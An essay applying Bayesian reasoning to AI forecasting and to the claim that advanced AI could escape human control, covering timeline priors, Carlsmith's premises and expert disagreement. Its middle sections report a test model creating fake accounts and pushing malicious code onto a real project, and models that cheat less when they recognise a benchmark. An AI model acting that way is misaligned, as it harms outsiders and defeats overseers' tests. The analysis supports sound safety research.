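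Kokotajlo and his colleagues admit in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows which time horizon is long enough, or whether any finite one is. People also disagree about whether each doubling of the horizon will come sooner than the last. By November the group had several other trends to use, including programmers' reports of how much AI speeds them up and the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI performs. Lifland and colleagues found that extending these trends gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028 for AI able to replace a company's researchers. Several of the trends describe the same company over the same months, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent trends would be.

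When there seems to be no reason to favour any option, people often give each the same probability. The result then depends on how they divide the options, as the running example shows:

| Options, each given an equal share | Gradual change | Fast change | Not on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual; fast; not on the list | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Gradual; fast with humans in control; fast with control lost; not on the list | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
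| As above, with gradual change also divided by who is in control | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

Under equal division, the probability of fast change goes from 0.33 to 0.50 and then to 0.40 as the list of options changes, without any new information about AI. Equal division is justified only to the extent that there are reasons to treat the options as alike, and a list written for convenience provides none.

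### A prior for the arrival of AGI

Time can be divided arbitrarily too. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) asked what probability people should assign to artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2036 if they knew only how much effort had gone into AI research and that it had not yet succeeded. AGI here means programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

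Davidson began with a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. It treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and initially treats every value of that chance between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After *n* failures and no successes, the chance of success on the next trial is 1/(*n* + 2). Counting from 1956, AI research had gone 64 years without producing AGI, so the rule gave a chance of 1/66 for the next year and about 20% for the 16 years to 2036.

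This figure is too high, because the same rule would have given researchers in 1956 a 50% chance of success in their first year and 91% within ten years. The ten-year figure falls to 83% if each trial lasts two years instead of one, and rises to 99% if each lasts a month.

Davidson therefore replaced the initial 50% with a lower first-year chance, 1/*N*, based on how long comparable projects take. In the simplest version, the probability of success within the next *m* years, after *n* years of failure, is

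$$P = \frac{m}{N + n + m - 1}$$

Laplace's rule is the case *N* = 2, which gives 16/81, or 0.20. Davidson preferred *N* = 300, which gives 16/379, or about 0.04. Switching from years to months no longer matters much, because the chance per trial shrinks as the number of trials grows.

Davidson used several reference classes to choose *N*. Eleven major scientific and technological achievements had taken a median of 75 years, but the list leaves out fields that failed, so Davidson's cautious estimate from this class was 1/300 a year. Notable mathematical conjectures were resolved at a rate of about 1/170 a year. Technologies that transform work and society are rare enough to suggest a chance below 1/130. Davidson considered all these arguments fairly weak and accepted anything from 1/1000 to 1/100.

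Measuring effort by researchers' time or computing power instead of calendar years raised the estimates, because both were growing quickly. After weighting the versions, Davidson estimated a probability of 8% by 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

The long record of failure had little effect on the result. With *N* = 300, 64 years without success lower the annual chance only from 1/300 to 1/364, because someone who expected the work to take centuries would not be surprised by a few decades of failure. Anyone who thought the chance of AGI by 2036 was much lower than 5% must have expected, before the research began, that it would take hundreds or thousands of years.

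Davidson deliberately left out evidence about how close AI systems already were to AGI, and noted in 2021 that including it should lower the near-term probabilities. The same kind of evidence now raises them. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if so, a 25% chance that they would agree by 2039. Together these imply about a 20% chance of agreement by 2039. Lifland and colleagues expect AGI much sooner.

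The 2021 figure can still serve as a starting point. Someone who gave an 8% probability to AGI by 2036 needs evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of 11.5 to reach 50%.

### Updating on an early proof

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, found with the company's AI, according to the newsletter Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median forecast from 17 people had been that AI would solve such a problem on its own in December 2035 (*When will AI solve a Millennium Problem*, 2024).

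The proof came early, but not as early as the forecasts suggest, because forecasters were predicting more than the discovery of a proof. The Metaculus question requires the AI to work independently and the proof to be published in a journal. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel had to predict when the body that awards the prize would recognise a solution, which it will not do until at least two years after publication. Some low forecasts for 2030 may have reflected that delay rather than doubts about AI.

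Suppose the evidence is that AI solves famous open problems years before most forecasters expected. In the running example, let its probability be 0.1 under gradual change and 0.5 under either kind of fast change. The catch-all hypothesis has no definite likelihood, but one can try several values:

| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood | Posterior if the catch-all's likelihood is 0.1 | If it is 0.3 | If it is 0.5 |
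|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual change | 0.40 | 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Fast change, humans in control | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Fast change, control lost | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Something not on the list | 0.15 | Unknown | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.22 |

Each hypothesis's posterior, or updated credence, is its prior times its likelihood, divided by the sum of these products for all four hypotheses. In the middle column the products are 0.04, 0.15, 0.075 and 0.045, which add up to 0.31, so gradual change gets 0.04/0.31, or about 0.13.

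Whatever likelihood we guess for the catch-all, from 0 to 1, the credence in gradual change would fall from 0.40 to between 0.10 and 0.15. The catch-all's own posterior, however, depends heavily on that guess.

The ratio between the two kinds of fast change stays at 2 to 1, because the evidence bears on speed and not on who is in control. The probability of loss of control rises from 0.15 to 0.24 in the middle column, but only because fast change becomes more likely. The claim that the proof is a sign of AI systems getting harder to control needs a separate argument.

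The update also lowers the chance that the five-year AI law will arrive in time to matter, from 0.57 to 0.41 in the middle case. Someone who treats the most likely hypothesis as certain goes from 0.9 to 0.4, because a different hypothesis is now the most likely. Their new estimate is close to 0.41 only by luck.

People who expect gradual change could reasonably reject the likelihood of 0.1. Their hypothesis is about how quickly society changes, and AI might prove theorems early while hospitals and courts adopted it slowly. If they put the likelihood at 0.4 and the catch-all's at 0.3, gradual change falls only from 0.40 to 0.37 and stays ahead of either kind of fast change. Most of the disagreement about what the proof shows is about the likelihood under gradual change. It is best to estimate this before the news arrives, because afterwards people can easily persuade themselves that their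 view predicted the result.

A second famous proof shouldn't count as much as the first. If the same improvement in AI produced both, the first proof makes the second fairly likely under every hypothesis, so the second does less to distinguish them. Multiplying by the same likelihoods again would lower the odds of gradual change against fast change with humans in control from 4:15 to 4:75, and most of that drop would come from counting one development twice.

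### Possibilities that nobody has stated

The catch-all's prior of 0.15 was as much a guess as its likelihood. In 1970 the philosopher and physicist Abner Shimony proposed including a catch-all hypothesis but giving it no number. A forecaster who follows Shimony can still compare the three stated hypotheses. If one of them is true, the update changes their probabilities from 0.47, 0.35 and 0.18 to 0.15, 0.57 and 0.28. But the forecaster can't estimate the overall chance that the law will arrive in time, because that depends on how much probability lies outside the list. A legislator needs that overall figure, so a rough number for the catch-all is more useful here than none.

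The historical record suggests that the probability reserved for hypotheses nobody has thought of should not be small. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher Kyle Stanford argued that scientists have repeatedly accepted a theory without thinking of others that fitted their evidence equally well and that later scientists adopted. His main cases of these "unconceived alternatives" are nineteenth-century theories of heredity, including Charles Darwin's. If the most capable investigators of a subject kept missing serious possibilities, people who predict an unprecedented technology are probably missing some too. The argument may be weaker for predictions about AI, because Stanford's cases are about fundamental theories, and a hypothesis as vague as "AI will change society quickly" covers many theories that nobody has yet worked out.

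Fitelson and Thomason (2008), in *Bayesians sometimes cannot ignore*, argue that even very implausible theories, including unstated ones, can matter, because a low prior does not limit how well a theory predicts the evidence. Suppose an AI model answers all ten questions on a new test correctly. A strong model would get each one right half the time and a weak model a fifth of the time, and the two start out equally likely. There is also a 1% chance that the answers leaked into the training data. A strong model would get a perfect score about once in a thousand tests, whereas a leak guarantees one, so the probability of a leak rises from 1% to 95%. Someone who had left out the leak would be almost certain that the model was strong.

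Bayes' rule only redistributes probability among hypotheses already under consideration, so it doesn't cover what to do when someone thinks of a new one. In *Reverse Bayesianism*, Karni and Vierø (2013) proposed that the probabilities of the old hypotheses should then stay in the same proportions to one another.

Under the lopsided AI hypothesis, AI transforms subjects where a computer can check the answers, such as mathematics and programming, but never changes most of society. This hypothesis was part of the catch-all until someone stated it. Suppose it takes 0.05 of the catch-all's original 0.15, leaving 0.10 for the rest. Suppose also that early proofs have a probability of 0.8 under lopsided AI and 0.3 under the rest of the catch-all.

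| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual change | 0.40 | 0.1 | 0.12 |
| Fast change, humans in control | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Fast change, control lost | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.22 |
| Lopsided AI | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.12 |
| Something still not on the list | 0.10 | 0.3 | 0.09 |

Adding lopsided AI as a hypothesis doesn't change the ratios between the probabilities of gradual change and the two kinds of fast change. The proof counts in favor of the new hypothesis even though the proof came before the hypothesis, but the prior has to be what the hypothesis would have deserved before the proof. People often invent a hypothesis to fit what they have just seen. If they also give it a high prior because it fits so well, they count the same evidence twice.

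Reverse Bayesianism does not determine how much probability a new hypothesis should get. The philosopher John Earman raised a related worry that if this probability is taken from a catch-all, later theories receive smaller and smaller shares. If the catch-all starts at 0.15 and each new theory takes a third of what remains, the first gets 0.05, the next 0.033 and the one after that 0.022, merely because of the order in which people thought of them. A forecaster can avoid this by raising the catch-all again when new ideas keep appearing, since each is a sign that the list was less complete than it seemed.

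Keeping the old proportions can also be a mistake. Planners who think of creeping dependence on AI may realise that it could happen during fast change too, which would give them a reason to change the 2 to 1 odds between the two fast hypotheses. A discovery can even eliminate an old possibility, and Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) extended the theory to allow for that. The rule works best as a default, so thinking of a new hypothesis shouldn't change the odds between two old ones unless it reveals something that bears on them differently.

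### Arguments with many steps

Forecasters can also estimate a hypothesis's probability by breaking it into steps and multiplying the probabilities of the steps. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2022) does this with six premises about what will happen by 2070. They concern AI systems that outperform the best people at tasks such as science or hacking, make plans, and understand how gaining power would help them. Carlsmith estimates the probability of each premise assuming the earlier ones are true.

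| Premise | Credence |
|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 0.65 |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 0.80 |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still seem attractive to use | 0.40 |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 0.65 |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 0.40 |
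| That loss is an existential catastrophe, drastically reducing the value of humanity's future | 0.95 |

Multiplying Carlsmith's probabilities for the premises gives about a 5% chance of catastrophe. He would have added a percentage point or two for catastrophes that do not fit every premise, and by May 2022 he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Optimistic values for the premises gave about 1%, and pessimistic values gave about 40%.

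The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has called this way of reasoning the multiple-stage fallacy, because it can make almost anything look unlikely. People dislike giving a step a very high probability. Someone who never gives a step more than 0.9 cannot get an overall probability above 0.53 with six steps or 0.35 with ten, however good the argument is.

They also find it hard to imagine that the earlier steps have already happened. Suppose two steps each have a probability of 0.4, but the second rises to 0.8 once the first has happened. The correct product is 0.32, but a person who forgets to adjust the second step gets 0.16. The conclusion can also be true even when one of the premises is false, so the product is only a lower bound.

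Carlsmith accepts that these biases are possible but replies that using fewer steps has biases of its own. If an outcome needs several things to happen, a single estimate can hide how much it requires. As a check, Carlsmith reduced the argument to three premises, with credences of 0.65, 0.35 and 0.20, and again got about 5%. Versions that asked about the chance of avoiding catastrophe gave about 95%. Carlsmith does not think this helps much, having grown used to the six premises. It is weak evidence, since anyone who knows the first answer can choose numbers that reproduce it. A more informative test would have one group estimate the steps and another estimate the conclusion directly.

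Splitting the argument into premises is useful even when the total probability is unreliable, because it shows which premises new evidence affects. The early proof mainly affects the premise that powerful systems will be possible. If that premise rises from 0.65 to 0.95 and the others stay the same, the total rises from 0.05 to 0.075. A person who thinks it should rise much further has to say which other premise the proof affects. They might argue, for example, that faster progress leaves less time to make the systems safe.

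### How far people move

Collins's *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment* summarises Tetlock's research on how closely political experts follow Bayes' rule. When events surprised them, the "foxes", who think flexibly, changed their beliefs about 59% as much as the rule required. The "hedgehogs", who rely on one big theory, changed theirs only 19% as much, and in some exercises they moved in the wrong direction.

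In the middle case of the running example, a person who follows Bayes' rule lowers the probability of gradual change from 0.40 to 0.13. Someone who updates as much as a typical fox lowers it to 0.24, and a typical hedgehog lowers it to 0.35. The hedgehog still considers gradual change most likely, because the probability of fast change with humans in control has not risen enough to overtake it.

The experts nearly always calculated the odds of an event as if their own view of the world were right, without considering how likely the event would be if that view were wrong. This looks like belief digitization outside the laboratory. Averaging several people's forecasts can correct some of the error. The hedgehogs' average forecast was more accurate than 95% of individual hedgehogs and about as accurate as the foxes' average forecast, presumably because people with different big theories make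 different mistakes.

Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Small steps to accuracy*, analysed more than 400,000 forecasts on almost 500 geopolitical questions and found that the most accurate forecasters made frequent, small updates. Less skilled forecasters tended to repeat their first estimate or make rare, large changes. This is compatible with Tetlock's result, since many small updates can add up to a large change. The forecasters who made small updates were also more accurate partly because their initial forecasts were better, so they had less to correct.

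AI forecasters may have updated their views too little. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts raised their average rating of AI's likely impact by 2040 from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-point scale, where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. Superforecasters raised theirs from 7.50 to 7.89. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with the following 18 months of progress and finds that superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI the most. This doesn't show how much forecasters should have raised their 2040 ratings, because AI's impact also depends on how quickly society adopts it.

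Sometimes the evidence does call for a large change in a forecast. After METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress, Lifland and colleagues kept only those of their model's simulated histories in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026. In those histories, the median date for AI able to replace a company's researchers was February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, the date moved later, because this implied slower growth between the two months.

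This applies Bayes' rule within one model and assumes that the model is right, although such a speed-up had less than a 4% chance even in the model's most aggressive version. Suppose someone began with a credence of 0.8 in the model and thought that, if it was wrong, the chance of such a speed-up was 0.3. Their credence in the model should fall to about 0.35, and they should then base most of their forecast on something other than the model. Lifland and colleagues did look for faults in the model but reached no firm conclusion about which assumptions had failed.

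## What counts as evidence for a claim about AI that cannot yet be tested?

Forecasters can check their predictions about the speed of AI progress within months, but nobody can yet test the claim that advanced AI could escape human control. The systems it describes don't exist, and by the time they do, it may be too late to act on the answer. People who argue about the claim therefore rely on indirect evidence: theoretical arguments, analogies, trends, demonstrations in today's models and expert opinion. Each of these supports the claim only if we would be more likely to see it if the claim were true than if it were false.

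The claim also needs to be precise before anyone can give it a probability. Here it means that, before 2100, people lose the ability to direct or stop the most capable AI systems. Survey questions are usually about narrower events, such as human extinction or the death of a tenth of the world's population. People could lose control of AI without either happening, so the survey figures don't directly estimate the probability of this claim.

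### Arguments, analogies and trends

The main theoretical argument is that power helps with almost any goal, so a capable AI whose goals differ from its makers' would have a reason to resist anyone who tried to stop it. Carlsmith sets out a careful version in six premises. The argument's survival through years of criticism counts as an observation, though the argument itself does not. We would expect it to survive if the claim is true, but it might well survive even if the claim is false, because nobody can yet run the experiment that would expose a mistaken step. The likelihood ratio for its survival is therefore above 1 but not far above it. Theory gives stronger support when it predicts something that people can look for in existing systems and that rival theories do not predict.

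A common analogy compares AI with the spread of humans, which often led to the extinction of less intelligent species, such as large mammals on most continents. Sceptics prefer to compare AI with earlier technologies, most of which changed the world slowly. A fitting analogy is almost no evidence by itself, since people can find one for nearly any conclusion. The extinctions are relevant only if they show a general rule, such as that more intelligent beings displace less intelligent ones, and if AI falls under it. People design, train and test AI systems, which the extinct species could not do with humans, and this is a reason to think that people will do better. In practice, an analogy is mostly useful for suggesting a reference class, and so a prior.

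Rapid growth in AI capabilities makes the claim more likely, because a system must be very capable to escape control. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 2% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100 if progress to 2030 was slow, and 10% if it was rapid. A catastrophe meant that more than a tenth of the people alive died within five years. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves less time to adapt. But the median expert thought a catastrophe unlikely even with rapid progress, so rapid growth in capabilities cannot settle who will be in control.

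Trends in oversight are more direct evidence about whether people will lose control of AI. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving system are weakening. This trend is more likely if people are going to lose control than if they are not, although they could still reverse it.

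### When nobody can find an alternative

Physicists have a similar problem with string theory, which they cannot test with existing equipment. Some trust it partly because nobody has found a good alternative. *The No Alternatives Argument* (2015), by the philosophers Richard Dawid, Stephan Hartmann and Jan Sprenger, proves that under fairly weak conditions, failing to find an alternative is evidence for a theory. A theory is more likely to be right if it has few possible rivals, and scientists are more likely to find no rivals if few exist. Their failure therefore makes it more probable that few exist, which makes the theory more probable too. The proof assumes, among other things, that the failure bears on the theory's truth only through the number of rivals, and that people are not already certain how many rivals there are.

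Suppose that a theory has either no rivals, in which case it is true, or four, in which case it has a 1 in 5 chance of being true. If both cases are equally likely, the theory's probability is 0.60. Scientists then search for rivals and find none. If they would have missed all four half the time, the probability of there being no rivals rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and the theory's probability becomes

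$$\frac{2}{3} \times 1 + \frac{1}{3} \times \frac{1}{5} \approx 0.73$$

But if the problem is so hard that they would have missed all four 95% of the time, the theory's probability rises only to 0.61. Dawid and colleagues accept that the argument's strength depends on the problem's difficulty, which scientists have to judge on other grounds.

The physicist Carlo Rovelli objected in *The Dangers of Non-Empirical Confirmation* (2016) that "confirmation" is a misleading word for non-empirical support. In Bayesian theory it covers any rise in probability, however small, whereas scientists use it for evidence strong enough to rely on. Daniele Oriti, another physicist, argued in *No Alternative to Proliferation* that scientists can't judge whether a theory has rivals until they have worked hard to develop some, and that confidence in the leading theory discourages them from trying. Stanford's history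 of unconceived alternatives also supports Oriti's argument.

The original argument gives little support to the claim about AI, because rival claims are easy to state. People might keep control through a fast transformation, or AI might change society slowly enough for them to correct their mistakes. A variant of the argument does apply. Nobody has found a reliable way to control AI much more capable than people, which is some evidence that no such method exists. Researchers were certain to fail if there is no method, but because the field is young, they might have had a 0.8 chance of failing even if there is one. That gives a likelihood ratio of 1.25. Several decades of well-funded failure would be stronger evidence. If researchers had only a 0.3 chance of missing an existing method in that time, the ratio would be 3.3.

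Sceptics can similarly point out that nobody has described a route to loss of control that people could not block, but this too is weak evidence as long as few people have looked for one.

### A real attack during a test

In a July 2026 exercise, AISI asked Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards Anthropic puts on its public models were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it (AISI, 2026). The attack did no real-world harm.

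The incident would be much weaker evidence if the model had good reason to believe that its targets were part of the simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) by rebuilding the exercise with simulated targets. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though to a lesser degree. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

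Suppose conduct of this kind has a probability of 0.8 if AI is going to escape control and 0.4 if it is not. The likelihood ratio is only 2, because a system can overstep its limits in pursuit of an assigned task and still be easy to switch off. Mythos 5 was trying to finish an exercise, and nothing in the accounts suggests that it tried to prevent its shutdown.

The weight of a demonstration also depends on how many places people looked before they found it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four earlier cases in which Claude models broke into real systems. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. In all four, the model had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Most of the transcripts searched showed no sign of internet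 access, so the model had little chance to reach a real system in them, and four in 481 million therefore isn't a rate of misbehaviour. The search does suggest that severe cases are rare outside hacking exercises.

### Tests that models recognise

Good behaviour in tests is evidence that a model is aligned, meaning that it reliably acts as its makers intend. But a misaligned model that recognises a test may behave well until the test is over. Suppose that an aligned model behaves well in 95% of tests and that a misaligned one, because it recognises many of them, does so in 80%. The likelihood ratio of a pass is then

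$$\frac{0.95}{0.80} \approx 1.19$$

Someone who thought an aligned and a misaligned model equally likely would raise their credence in alignment from 50% to 54% after a pass. A failure is more informative. It would lower that credence from 50% to 20%, because a misaligned model is four times as likely to fail as an aligned one (20% against 5%).

The 80% could arise in the following way. The misaligned model behaves as well as the aligned one whenever it recognises a test, and behaves well only 20% of the time otherwise. If it recognises 80% of the tests, it will pass 80% of them. The value of a pass falls quickly as recognition improves:

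| Share of tests that the misaligned model recognises | Share it passes | Likelihood ratio of a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 4.75 |
| 50% | 57.5% | 1.65 |
| 80% | 80% | 1.19 |
| 96% | 92% | 1.03 |
| 100% | 95% | 1.00 |

Running more tests provides only limited further evidence. Ten passes, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.19, would multiply the odds of alignment by 5.6 if the results were independent. But a model that recognises one test will probably recognise others like it, so the tenth pass adds less evidence than the first.

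Recent models often consider whether they are being tested. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of runs of one of AISI's pre-release tests. This figure is separate from the 96% in the table. Testers can therefore no longer assume that the model takes the situation for real. The finding doesn't show how much the model's behaviour would differ if it did, because a model can raise the possibility of a test and dismiss it, or accept it and behave the same way.

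Anthropic's own audits came closer to answering that question. Its investigators used tools that read a model's internal states, and they linked awareness of a test to a specific choice the model made in 43% of the transcripts from Mythos 5.2 and 36% of those from Opus 5.5, another recent model. But *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether the awareness made behaviour better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, a reader cannot tell how far to discount the good results.

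One way to check whether a model behaves differently when it knows it is being tested is to run the same test with and without telling it. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports such an experiment, using a task on which the model could cheat by taking a shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark that measures agents' behaviour. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used one artificial environment, and its author calls the result very tentative. If it holds up, a tester who had seen only the 7% would have underestimated the cheating by a factor of about five.

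Models' awareness of being tested also makes the July incident harder to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in later tests, and that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether improved training or this awareness explains the difference. Better behavior would be a reason to worry less about loss of control if it came from improved training, but not if it came from awareness, which would also make future tests less useful.

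### What expert opinion adds

Experts might know something that others do not, but their views on this subject vary widely. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put the chance of human extinction within the next few decades at 25%, while the median expert on a large panel gives an AI-related catastrophe a 2% chance by 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). With opinion so divided, we could expect some experts to be worried whether or not the worry is justified. People who fear AI are also more likely to go into AI safety, so concern among safety researchers partly reflects who chooses the field.

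Expert opinion overlaps with the other evidence too. The experts have read the same arguments and heard about the same incidents as everyone else. Suppose that someone starts with a credence of 0.20 in the claim, having already taken the analogies into account, and adopts these illustrative numbers:

| Observation | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if it is false | Likelihood ratio |
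|---|---|---|---|
| The theoretical argument survives criticism | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| AI capabilities grow quickly | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Models overstep their limits in tests | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 |
| Many experts are worried | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 |

Multiplying all four ratios gives 6.75, which raises the credence from 0.20 to 0.63. But if the experts are worried mainly because of the first three observations, their worry adds little to the evidence from those observations. Lowering the ratio for expert opinion to 1.1 to reflect this gives a credence of 0.55. A sceptic who also rated each of the first three observations at 1.1 would have a credence of 0.27. Small disagreements about several weak pieces of evidence can therefore produce a large disagreement about the claim.

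### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out whether people with opposite views on AI risk could persuade each other. It recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 who were sceptical. The concerned participants were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, wrote forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The journal *Risk Analysis* published a version of the study in December 2025.

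Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The median sceptic began at 0.10% and ended at 0.12%. The median concerned participant went from 25% to 20%, but often not because of anything the sceptics had said. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after GPT-4's release. A sceptic would need evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of just over 200 to move from 0.12% to 20%.

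Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding alone does not explain their disagreement. They also agreed on more than their headline figures suggest. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. For a wider set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the median forecast was 30% among the sceptics and 40% among the concerned group. They disagreed most about timing. The concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450.

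The two groups also weighed indirect evidence differently. Concerned participants were willing to rely on theoretical arguments with many steps, and they started from the analogy with species that humans had driven to extinction. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. They doubted that long arguments helped much with forecasting but said they would change their minds if AI systems demonstrated dangerous capabilities. A group that gives theoretical arguments a likelihood ratio near 1 will hardly change its view after hearing more of them, so eight more weeks might have made little difference.

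The July 2026 incident is partly the kind of evidence the sceptics asked for, since a model attacked real people without permission. But the model did not copy itself or evade shutdown, the capabilities they had discussed. Nobody has reported how the participants responded to the incident.

### How much a crux is worth

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would change their views on the risk by 2100. A good crux must be able to move a person a long way, and the answer that moves them must be reasonably likely. The institute gives the example of a concerned participant who puts the risk at 25% and finds a question with a 20% chance of being answered yes. A yes would lower their estimate to 6.2%, and a no would raise it to 29.7%. The two possible estimates have to average out to the present one:

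$$0.20 \times 6.2\% + 0.80 \times 29.7\% = 25\%$$

If they did not, the participant could predict which way the answer would move them, and ought to have moved already.

To measure what the answer is worth, one can compare it with an oracle who reveals whether the catastrophe will happen. Uncertainty about an event with probability *p* has a standard measure, called entropy:

$$h(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p) \log_2 (1-p)$$

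Entropy is 0 when *p* is 0 or 1 and greatest when *p* is one half. The concerned participant's entropy is 0.811 now and will be 0.769 on average after they learn the answer. The oracle would bring it down to 0, so the crux is worth 0.042/0.811, or about 5% as much as the oracle. The institute's matching example is a sceptic at 1%, who would move to 3.37% if the answer to their own question were yes and to 0.41% if it were no. That question has a 20% chance of a yes and is worth about 9% as much as the oracle. At least half of the participants in each group found a question worth 5% to 10% or more.

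Two people can both expect to learn a lot from the answer to a question without expecting their views to move closer together. Suppose the concerned participant and the sceptic had given these answers about the same question. A yes would leave them 2.8 percentage points apart and a no 29.3 points apart. Weighting these gaps by the 20% chance of a yes and the 80% chance of a no gives an expected gap of 24 points, the same as today. When two people agree on how likely each answer is, the expected gap between them cannot shrink unless one of the answers would make the sceptic the more worried of the two. So if a crux is expected to reduce disagreement, the two people usually disagree about how likely each answer is.

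The best question the participants found was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics would become more worried if it did. If it didn't, the concerned group would be reassured, because AI would have advanced for years without the danger appearing. For the median pair, the institute expected the answer to narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48, or by about 5%.

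Many of the most debated subjects, including the near-term economic effects of AI, were poor cruxes. The concerned group's best questions were about progress in alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power in harmful ways. Both groups would learn a lot from hearing that their own peers had changed their minds, presumably because they would infer that something important had happened.

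Answering several cruxes would narrow the gap further, but nobody knows by how much, since the answers are probably related. For example, an AI system that can copy itself is more likely to do well on other tests of dangerous capability.

### Does short-run accuracy show whom to trust?

If the evidence cannot settle the matter, one could ask which side has forecast better so far. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions about threats to humanity. By 2025 it could score 38 of them, and it published the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

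Both the experts and the superforecasters underestimated AI. The experts had put the chance of AI's 2025 gold medal at the mathematics olympiad at 8.6%, and the superforecasters had put it at 2.3%. Across this question and three others about AI test scores, the experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters gave them 9.7%. On each question, the experts' probability was between 2.2 and 3.7 times the superforecasters'. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65, which would be overwhelming evidence for the experts' view of AI if the questions were independent, but they aren't, because the same improvement in language models lies behind all four outcomes.

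The experts and the other group were about equally accurate across all the scored questions. Both overestimated progress in green technology, the experts more so. Individual forecasters in either group did no better than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast.

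The institute had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose views on long-term risk to trust, but the most accurate quarter of forecasters were not consistently more or less worried about risks by 2100 than the least accurate quarter. Only a few of the 38 questions were about AI, and many concerned things that change slowly or rarely happen, so the test could easily have missed a real connection. More of the questions will have answers in 2030.

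Even a clear connection might not extend to loss of control. Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that people with good records on AI have mostly predicted technical progress, where trends are smooth, but that what happens next will depend more on politics, the economy and culture, which they have predicted less accurately. The same doubt applies to AI systems that make forecasts. They now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but Alexander (2026) points out in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that nobody yet knows how fast that skill fades on unusual ones. Forecasters can practise on hundreds of elections and price movements, but they can't learn from earlier cases of people losing control of more capable machines, because there are none.

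### The expert panel and the Riemann hypothesis

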